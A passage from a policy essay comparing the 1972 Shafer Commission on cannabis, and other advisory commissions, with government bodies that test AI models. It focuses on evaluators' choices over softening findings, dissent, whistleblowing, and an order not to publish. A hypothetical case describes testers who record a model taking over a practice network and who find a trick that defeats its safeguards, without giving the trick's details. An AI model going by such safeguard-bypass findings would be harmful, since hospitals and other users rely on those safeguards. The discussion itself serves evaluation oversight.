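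The Shafer Commission's members could defend their work after 1973 because all of it had been published. Ungerleider, for example, needed nobody's permission to discuss a public appendix. A tester who leaves an AI evaluation body, however, may have signed an agreement not to discuss unpublished results.

### Softening the wording or leaving out the advice

The easiest way for an evaluator to placate a minister annoyed by its report is to soften the report. Sometimes that is reasonable, because a provocative phrase can distract readers from a sound result. DiChiara and Galliher found that state bills to "legalize" cannabis failed, while narrower ones had a chance. In Mississippi, an insurance executive who wanted reform spent hours negotiating a bill's wording with the head of the state narcotics bureau. The bureau chief replaced "civil" before "offense" with "misdemeanor," the executive crossed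 that out too, and they settled on "offense." The bill passed in 1977, after two earlier defeats.

Those two men were bargaining over a recommendation, and anyone could read the result. Softening a finding is different because readers can't see what the testers took out. Testers can judge a proposed edit by whether it would change a careful reader's estimate of what the model can do. Deleting the word "alarming" wouldn't change that estimate, but if testers change "seven of ten attempts" to "some attempts," a hospital manager may prepare for a much smaller danger.

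Evaluators can also report findings without recommendations, which makes a report harder to dismiss. If the commission had offered no advice, Nixon would have had to dispute its evidence or stay silent.

The drawback is that many readers want to know what to do. Carter cited the commission's recommendation, not its figures on heroin, and a legislator can copy a one-ounce limit into a bill more easily than a table of survey results. AI testers could publish practical precautions separately. For example, a hospital can follow the advice "Keep this model off computers that connect to patient records" without anyone having to decide whether the model should be on sale.

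### Finding other readers

Publishing methods and data lets people use a finding even if they distrust the body that produced it. The 1972 petitioners used the appendix this way. For an AI test, the body would publish the instructions testers gave the model, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and a record of what happened. Critics will find mistakes in that record and a company's lawyers will exploit them, but the testers should still want to know about the mistakes. Some details would help attackers, so testers can share those privately with another qualified team, which can repeat the work.

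Testimony lets legislators ask about whatever a report left out. Pat Horton, the Oregon district attorney who had stopped prosecuting possession, testified in at least four other states, and all four later changed their laws, though states that invited him were probably interested already. American officials normally have to clear prepared testimony with the White House, but they cannot easily script their answers to questions. A tester who testifies risks becoming one party's favorite witness, and the other party may stop believing her.

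States, companies and foreign institutes may also be able to act when a national government will not. The cannabis report mattered to states because they wrote most of the laws on possession. With AI, the most useful outside reader is usually the developer, because it can repair the safeguards. Reporting results to the developer is also an ordinary part of testing. A state that buys software for its hospitals has a good claim to a warning too. Foreign institutes can check a result and may publish it. But a tester who sends unpublished results abroad without authority may break the law, and will certainly make it easier for officials to call her disloyal. Lobbying a state legislature against the president's policy is also not a tester's job, even if her evidence is good.

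### Dissent, resignation and whistleblowing

A recorded dissent preserves a view that the majority or the director rejected. The commission rejected Rogers and Carter's position on a civil fine, but most of the eleven states ended up near it. A dissent weakens the body's authority somewhat, because a government that dislikes the main finding will quote the dissenters. Dissenters also need a right to have their views put on file. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for staff who hold a differing professional opinion, and an AI testing office with a single director needs something similar.

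Resigning attracts attention, but an official can do it only once. In July 2010 the head of Statistics Canada, Munir Sheikh, resigned while ministers were replacing the compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey. They had implied that his agency was comfortable with the change. In his statement, he said only that a voluntary survey could not substitute for a mandatory census. He was right to confine himself to that technical finding, and nobody could say afterward that the statisticians had agreed. The government still made the change. The response rate fell from about 94% to about 69%, and a new government brought the compulsory form back for the 2016 census.

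Resigning makes most sense when officials are using an evaluator's name to support a claim she knows is false. Otherwise she may do more good by staying, since a small office may have nobody to replace her.

Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures that an employer has not approved. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, an abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." Since 2012 it has also covered reports of censored research, if the censorship would lead to one of these problems. When information is classified, or a statute specifically forbids its release, the act generally requires the employee to report to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general. A separate 1912 law protects federal employees' right to give information to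 Congress.

The act can even protect someone who goes to a reporter. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had revealed a plan to take marshals off some long flights. A department regulation forbade the disclosure, but the court held that only a statute could take away his protection. The remedy can be slow, as MacLean had lost his job nine years earlier. The act also leaves out some policy-making posts, so it may protect a tester better than her director. And it relies on officials whom the president has been willing to dismiss, including inspectors general and, in February 2025, the head of the office that handles whistleblower complaints. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 similarly makes it much easier to justify a report to an employer or a regulator than one to the press.

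### Restraint or candor

Evaluators who favor restraint argue that a testing body depends on access. Developers lend it unreleased models voluntarily, and ministers let it into meetings. If it embarrasses them, it may soon have nothing to test. These evaluators think that raising a fault privately and getting it fixed does more good than publishing a report that gets the office closed.

Robert DuPont, the psychiatrist who ran the White House drug abuse office from June 1973, is about the best example from the cannabis story of someone who waited to voice an unwelcome view. He had opposed jail for possession since 1970. He later said that, knowing Nixon's feelings, he "carefully avoided any comment on the issue" until Nixon left. Three months after the resignation, he gave the main speech at NORML's conference and called for replacing jail with a small fine. His endorsement carried far more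 weight because he was the president's top drug adviser than it would have if Nixon had already dismissed him.

But DuPont had to wait more than a year, during which no state followed Oregon, and the wait ended because of Watergate, which he could not have planned on. An AI evaluation body can't wait for a new president if the model it is testing goes on sale in 30 days. DuPont was also holding back a recommendation. He would not be an example to follow if he had hidden evidence that a drug was killing people.

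The argument for candor is that readers cannot tell a softened finding from an accurate one. Suppose an office tests 20 models and finds serious weaknesses in four, minor ones in six and none of note in ten. If it reports this plainly, a hospital knows which four to avoid. If it describes both serious and minor weaknesses as "some concerns," the hospital must either rule out all ten models with that label or pick one of them with a 40% chance that its weaknesses are serious. The government loses as well, because once people learn that the office softens its findings, they have less reason to trust its clean reports on the other ten models.

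Much of the disagreement is about whether an evaluation body gains influence by showing restraint. CAISI's record is discouraging, since it stayed silent on American models and still had little say over Mythos and Fable. But it might have fared even worse if it had been more outspoken.

It seems best for evaluators to report their findings candidly and show restraint in nearly everything else. They can give the minister a day's warning, avoid loaded language, leave the policy to her and decline television interviews. They should not change a result, or skip a test because they can guess the result. If the government closes the office for reporting accurately, the public at least knows that it has lost its testers, which it would not know if the evaluators had changed results or skipped tests to suit the government.

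### An order not to publish

In the hospital example, the evaluators finished on March 1, having recorded seven takeovers in ten attempts and found a trick that beat the safeguards. The health secretary had already promised the model to public hospitals. Suppose the evaluators work for CAISI under present law, their report is unclassified, and on March 5 a Commerce Department official tells them not to publish it. The model goes on sale on March 31.

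The order is probably lawful, because no statute gives the evaluators a right to publish. That does not settle what they ought to do, as the table shows.

| Step | May they do it? | Ought they to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change "seven of ten" to "some" | Probably, if a superior approves | No |
| Tell the developer how they beat the safeguards | Yes, under the testing agreement | Yes, at once |
| Ask for the order and its reasons in writing | Yes | Yes |
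| Take the finding to an inspector general or a congressional committee | Yes, with care over company secrets | Yes, if the department will not warn hospitals |
| Tell a reporter about the seven takeovers | Uncertain | Only if everything else has failed |
| Post the trick online | Almost certainly not | No |
| Resign and say nothing | Yes | Rarely |

The evaluators should tell the developer first because it can act fastest. If it blocks the trick by March 20, they should test again and update the part of the report about safeguards. They should leave in the seven takeovers, which show what the model can do once somebody finds another way past the safeguards.

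Asking for the order in writing often helps. The official may have wanted only to keep the trick secret, and the evaluators can then offer a summary without it. Or he may drop the order because he doesn't want his name on it. If he does put it in writing, an inspector general will later have a document to examine. The evaluators should also file the signed report as it stood on March 5, so that anyone can compare it with later versions.

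If the department has neither allowed a summary nor warned the hospitals within about a week, the evaluators should go to the inspector general and to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees. They should send the results and the order, but not their opinion of the health secretary. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose companies' confidential information without authority, so a lawyer should check the material first. The department might respond by classifying the report. A 2009 executive order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, and employees may challenge a classification, but until a challenge succeeds, they must use channels cleared for classified information.

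Going to a reporter is a harder case. After MacLean's victory, the law might protect a tester who revealed an unclassified danger to public safety, but she would lose that protection if the results counted as the developer's confidential information, as they might. Even if she doesn't care about her own career, she has good reason to try the inspector general and Congress first, because a leak would have consequences for whoever tests the next model.

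Suppose five developers each lend CAISSI four unreleased models a year, and a leak persuades two of them to stop. The center loses eight tests a year. If one model in ten has a serious weakness that nobody else would find before release, the center will miss about four such weaknesses over five years, in exchange for publicizing one. The leak would also give the government an excuse to control the center more closely, and the next minister to receive a bad result could dismiss it as the work of activists. Evaluators who tried to block the release themselves, or who campaigned against the health secretary, would do the same damage with less excuse, because people trust evaluators partly for keeping to testing.

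Silence can harm later evaluators too, since an official who gets away with ordering it once will do so again, so evaluators should push hard on the lawful routes. If all of those failed and the evaluators had strong reason to expect that patients would die, one of them might be justified in warning hospitals directly, even if doing so were illegal. She should tell them what to disconnect without revealing the trick, and she should expect to lose her job.

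## How well the 1972 case fits AI evaluation

The cannabis report is a guide for AI evaluators only as far as their situation resembles the Shafer Commission's. Nobody appears to have published this comparison before. The nearest work is a report on AI in criminal justice from Stanford Law School (2026), which compares possible AI governance bodies with federal advisory committees, legislative agencies, sentencing commissions and congressional committees. The argument from precedent is therefore made here, and it belongs to no school of thought:

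1. The Shafer Commission told a president something he did not want to hear, and he rejected its advice.
2. This is what usually happens to expert bodies that bring a government unwelcome news.
3. AI evaluation bodies resemble the commission in the ways that matter.
4. The commission was right, so the country lost something when Nixon rejected its advice.
5. Therefore governments will usually disregard unwelcome findings about AI models, and the public will be worse off.

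The claim about Nixon is true, although he rejected only the recommendation, not the findings. The claims about typical outcomes, resemblance and accuracy are less well supported.

### Other commissions of the period

Four other expert bodies of those years gave governments advice they disliked. A fifth, in the Netherlands, gave advice that its government largely followed.

| Subject and year | Who chose the members | What they concluded | What the government did |
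|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disorders, US, 1968 | President Johnson | White racism was a main cause of the riots, and cities needed far more spending | Johnson mostly ignored it |
| Obscenity, US, 1970 | Johnson, with one replacement by Nixon | No good evidence that pornography causes crime, so adults should be free to buy it | Nixon rejected it, and the Senate condemned it by 60 votes to 5 |
| Population, US, 1972 | Nixon chose 20 and Congress four | Further growth had no substantial benefit, and access to contraception and abortion should widen | Nixon rejected the advice on abortion and on contraceptives for minors |
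| Cannabis, UK, 1968 | A standing government advisory committee | Cannabis was physically less dangerous than alcohol, and penalties were too high | Ministers refused to cut penalties but accepted some other points |
| Drugs, Netherlands, 1972 | A junior health minister | The health risks of cannabis were relatively limited, and users should not go to prison | Parliament changed the law in 1976 |

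The civil disorders commission, under Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois, embarrassed Johnson by implying that his social programs were not working. Tama (2011) writes in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that its report sold more than two million copies but produced no significant change in policy. That is slightly harsh, since about six weeks after the report Congress passed a fair housing law that the commission had asked for, though the murder of Martin Luther King the week before probably did more than the report to get the law passed.

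Nixon inherited the obscenity commission and called its conclusions "morally bankrupt." Charles Keating, the only member Nixon appointed, went to court and briefly delayed publication while he wrote a dissent. The population commission is a closer parallel to the Shafer Commission because Nixon had asked Congress to create it and had chosen most of its members. It reported in the same month as the Shafer Commission and also disappointed him.

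Barbara Wootton, a social scientist and member of the House of Lords, led the British inquiry. The Home Office's *Wootton Report* proposed cutting the maximum prison sentence for cannabis offenses from ten years to two in the higher courts, and from twelve months to four in magistrates' courts. Home Secretary James Callaghan refused, telling Parliament in January 1969 that lower penalties would suggest the government took "a less than serious view" of drug-taking (Hansard, 1969). Nixon later worried about sending the wrong signal too. Callaghan also pointed out that the advisory committee had started the inquiry without a specific request from the government. AI evaluators who choose their own subjects can expect the same objection.

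Wootton had more influence than this suggests. Callaghan accepted that the country needed more research, and he sympathized with limiting the rule that let courts convict people who did not know they had the drug. The 1971 drugs act grew out of a bill he introduced the year before, according to Roffey (2021). It halved the maximum sentence for possessing cannabis to five years but raised the maximum for supplying it to fourteen. In 1969 Quintin Hogg, speaking for the opposition, had insisted that the burden of proof lay on anyone who wanted to "go soft on soft drugs," according to Hansard. By 1973 he was Lord Chancellor, as Lord Hailsham, and he advised magistrates to reserve prison mainly for large-scale traffickers.

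### Why the Dutch government listened

Pieter Baan, a chief inspector of mental health, led the Dutch inquiry, which reported a month before Shafer's. Its members included senior Justice Ministry officials and the chief of the Amsterdam police. A new Opium Act in 1976 made possessing a small amount of cannabis a minor offense. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Drugs policy in the Netherlands* (1995) still traced the country's approach to the 1972 recommendations.

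Cohen (1994), in *The case of the two Dutch drug policy commissions*, attributes Baan's success largely to the people he was advising. The Justice Ministry already wanted to keep lawbreakers out of prison where it could. Newspapers had run sympathetic articles about cannabis users, and the country had little experience of strict drug laws. The justice minister even thought the report too conservative. The government was less lenient about other drugs, raising the maximum sentence for trafficking in them from four years to twelve. Cohen, citing a member of an earlier Dutch commission, attributes this to the Arab oil boycott, which left ministers dependent on Germany and Britain for oil and afraid of offending them.

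*The Dutch Cannabis Debate, 1968–1976* gives Baan's reasoning less credit for decriminalization. It concludes from arguments inside the ministries that the change resulted mostly from an absence of policy and a late adjustment to what was already happening.

On either account, Baan did not have to overcome a hostile government, so his case can't show that good evidence changes policy when ministers dislike it. Nixon also took a commission's advice when it suited him. During his 1968 campaign, he had promised to end the draft. One of his commissions later helped lead to the all-volunteer military, according to Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*.

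### How often governments take the advice

The political scientist Thomas Wolanin counted 99 presidential advisory commissions between 1945 and 1973. Hagenstein (1977), in *Commissions and Public Land Policies*, reports that presidents supported major recommendations from 68% of the commissions Wolanin examined, and that major recommendations from 58% were put into effect. Moore (1985), in *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission*, cites Wolanin as finding that over two-thirds had at least one main recommendation adopted. Moore may have confused support with adoption, because Hagenstein reports the two separately.

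Even a 58% success rate is much higher than the popular view of commissions would suggest. But Wolanin studied only commissions that the president alone appointed, so the Shafer Commission, which had four members from Congress, would not have qualified. His percentages also combine welcome and unwelcome advice. Hagenstein quotes the journalist Elizabeth Drew's list of reasons for appointing a commission, and the first is to get distinguished people's blessing for something a president wants to do anyway. Suppose 70 of 100 commissions tell the president roughly what he hoped to hear, and 50 of those succeed. If 58 succeed in total, then only 8 of the other 30 do, or 27%. The 70 and the 50 are invented, but commissions that give unwelcome advice very likely succeed less often than average.

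In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials and had them rate commissions' impact on policy from one to five. According to Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, the median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. People who had served on a commission may have overrated its impact, but Tama also checked whether the government had adopted the main proposals within two years.

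Amy Zegart, another political scientist, was more pessimistic. She reviewed twelve commissions and task forces that examined American intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 11 attacks. Most of them called for similar reforms, and the government did little. She and Tama disagree partly because he counts a commission as successful if it prompts a new law or policy, whether or not the policy works. Timing also matters, because Tama found that commissions have the most impact after a crisis, and most of the panels Zegart studied reported before one.

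Neglected findings are sometimes revived only after a disaster, which is discouraging for AI evaluators, whose job is to find dangers before anyone gets hurt. In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The new administration largely ignored it. After September 11 a senator took up the commission's main proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security by the end of 2002. A neglected finding that an AI model could be used to attack hospitals might also be revived, but only after hospitals had been attacked.

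By Tama's criteria, the Shafer Commission had poor prospects whatever Nixon thought of cannabis. Congress had created it, no sudden disaster had forced politicians to act, and five members had recorded reservations. A testing office inside the executive branch with a narrow technical mandate might do better, if it is enough like a commission for the criteria to apply.

### Why ignored reports become famous

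When a government follows a report, people remember the resulting law or agency and forget the report. Few Americans, for example, could name the commission behind the Federal Reserve. But campaigners have a reason to keep quoting a rejected report for fifty years.

The distortion can be large. If 58 of 100 reports succeed and 42 fail, and people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will remember 21 failures and about 6 successes. Anyone who judges from memory will then put the failure rate at 78% instead of 42%. The American and British bodies in the table are also well known partly because governments rejected their recommendations, so adding them to the Shafer Commission does not produce a fair sample.

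Governments therefore probably do not usually ignore expert bodies. It is more plausible that they usually reject advice they dislike on subjects that voters see as moral, such as drugs, sex and race. Tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons are more like the national security panels in Tama's study, which have a mixed record.

### Where the two settings differ

The Shafer Commission delivered a single cannabis report, whereas a testing office may write dozens of reports on different models. In 1972 the commission had no earlier warnings to check against events, but after three years of AI testing, officials can check what attackers did with the models an office called dangerous. A series of rejections also shows motive more clearly than a single one. Nixon may have had a decent reason for rejecting one report. A secretary who rejects nine unwelcome findings about a favored company and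 accepts nine similar ones about its rivals is clearly not basing those decisions on the quality of the tests. But a permanent office, unlike the commission, has a future to protect, so continuous testing helps evaluators mainly if they can publish their results.

The second difference is that an AI evaluation is harder to repeat, which weakens the evaluators' position. A sociologist who doubted the commission's National Survey could have run another one. Only the developer can supply a copy of an unreleased AI model, so outsiders can't easily contradict a minister who dismisses the result. They can run their own tests once the model is on sale, but by then any warning is late. The lack of an outside check is most serious when the same officials set the standard and judge whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes the executive order of June 2026 for this and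 proposes bringing in federally funded research centers as outside assessors.

AI evaluators also have less time to influence decisions than Baan and Shafer had. The Dutch changed their law four years after Baan reported, and American states were still using Shafer's report in 1978, so rejection delayed the advice without making it useless. A finding about an AI model may have to influence a decision within a month, and newer models may make it irrelevant within a year. AI evaluators therefore can't rely on good evidence being considered eventually, as it was with cannabis. The test can stay useful longer than the finding. If a minister ignores a result, the testers can run the same test on the next model, and her successor will see both results.

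The last difference seems to favor AI evaluators. Much of the cannabis dispute concerned what Hogg called "a social and political judgment," on which Parliament may overrule a committee. Whether a model can take over a practice network is a factual question, so a government has fewer honest grounds to disagree.

But the measurements are less settled than this suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that cyber, chemical and biological capabilities still lack agreed evaluation methods, and that OpenAI's policy blueprint would have CAISI develop them later, together with the companies it measures. A minister who dislikes a finding can therefore attack the test. A bad technical excuse may be safer for the minister than a bad moral one, because very few voters can tell whether a simulated network was realistic enough, whereas they could judge Nixon's objection to a half-legal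 drug for themselves.

### Findings of more danger and findings of less

The commission found less danger than the president had claimed. The precedent might appeal both to people who think fears of AI are exaggerated, because experts found something frightening to be mostly harmless, and to people who think governments conceal the dangers of AI, because the president dismissed the experts. Neither group can draw conclusions about AI models from it. The case concerns how a government treated an unwelcome finding, and a finding can be unwelcome because it is alarming or because it is reassuring.

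It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous capability than to show that it lacks one. A model that takes over a practice network even once is capable of doing so, but a model that succeeds in one attempt out of four will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Evaluators who report ten failures should include a figure like this, because officials who want good news will read ten failures as proof of safety.

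The harm from ignoring a finding also differs between the two cases. After Nixon rejected the commission's reassuring findings, the police went on arresting users, about 420,000 of them in 1973. The harm from those arrests was spread over many years, and a later government could stop it. If a government ignores a reassuring finding about an AI model, hospitals and security teams may lose a useful tool for a few months, whereas ignoring an alarming one may lead to sudden and irreversible damage. This is a reason to attach stronger duties to alarming findings, such as a short hold on release, but not to protect only the evaluators who produce them.

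Evaluators may prefer one finding over another. An office that gets more money when politicians are frightened has a reason to warn of danger, while an office under a minister who promotes AI has a reason not to. The Shafer Commission was temporary, so it had little funding to gain from either conclusion.

### Was the commission right?

A body can be right or wrong whether or not it is independent. The commission's disagreement with Nixon is good evidence that its members were not just trying to please him, but it is not evidence that they understood the drug. Fifty years of research now allow a partial check of their findings.

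The main report's unqualified statement that cannabis does not lead to physical dependence has held up worst. Psychiatrists now recognize a withdrawal syndrome among heavy users, with irritability, poor sleep and loss of appetite, and the American Psychiatric Association added it to its diagnostic manual in 2013. Withdrawal from cannabis is usually much milder than from heroin. The technical appendix ruled out only severe dependence, so it was more accurate than the main report, which is the volume most people read.

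The commission described psychosis as a rare reaction in predisposed people. Later studies suggest a larger risk for heavy users. In 2019 Marta Di Forti and colleagues compared 901 patients with a first episode of psychosis to 1,237 other people in Europe and Brazil. Compared with people who had never used cannabis, daily users had about three times the odds of a psychotic disorder, and daily users of strong cannabis had nearly five times the odds. In 2026 Kelly Young-Wolff and colleagues reported that, among more than 460,000 teenagers in northern California, those who said they had used cannabis in the past year were later diagnosed with a psychotic disorder about twice as often as the others.

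These studies do not prove that cannabis was the cause, because people prone to psychosis may be more likely to use it. Daniel Myran and colleagues examined the records of 13.6 million people in Ontario and reported in 2025 that the share of new schizophrenia cases associated with cannabis use disorder had risen from about 4% to about 10% as the law loosened. But the overall rate of new schizophrenia diagnoses stayed roughly level, which is surprising if cannabis was causing many additional cases. Diagnoses of unspecified psychosis did rise. Many researchers think heavy use contributes to some cases, but they disagree about how many.

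The drug has also become stronger. Cannabis seized by American authorities contained about 4% THC, its main intoxicating ingredient, in 1995 and about 16% in 2022. Samples from the 1970s were generally weaker still, although long storage may have lowered the readings. The Wootton inquiry had already noted that the resin common in Britain was stronger than the leaf Americans smoked, and that nobody had scientifically tested the long-term effects of regular use. A 2025 review in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, covering 99 studies, linked high-THC products to psychosis and cannabis use disorder.

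Americans also use cannabis far more heavily than they did in 1972. The commission's survey suggested that about 500,000 Americans used it several times a day. By 2022, according to the drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins, about 17.7 million used it daily or nearly so, more than drank alcohol that often. The two surveys asked different questions, but that can't explain so large a gap.

The commission was roughly right about most users in 1972, but many users today cannot safely rely on its reassurance. Readers who kept in mind its warnings about heavy use and wider availability would not have been badly misled.

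None of this vindicates Nixon, who did not accuse the commission of underestimating heavy use. Nor does evidence that heavy use is harmful settle whether the police should arrest users, any more than it does for alcohol. It does strengthen the commission's case against legal sale. (Potency was rising well before the first legal shops opened, so commercial sale cannot be the whole explanation.)

Findings about AI models go out of date much faster than findings about cannabis, sometimes without any change to the model. Suppose testers report in March that a model failed to take over a practice network in ten attempts of two hours each. In June another team gives the same model better tools and twelve hours per attempt, and it succeeds in four out of ten. The March result was accurate, but a minister who quotes it in July as proof of safety is misleading people. Evaluators can make such misuse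 harder by putting the model's version, its tools and the time limit in the same sentence as the result, and by stating what would make them test again. Congress never created the successor the Shafer Commission had asked for, so no later commission had the job of checking whether the 1972 findings still described the cannabis people were smoking.
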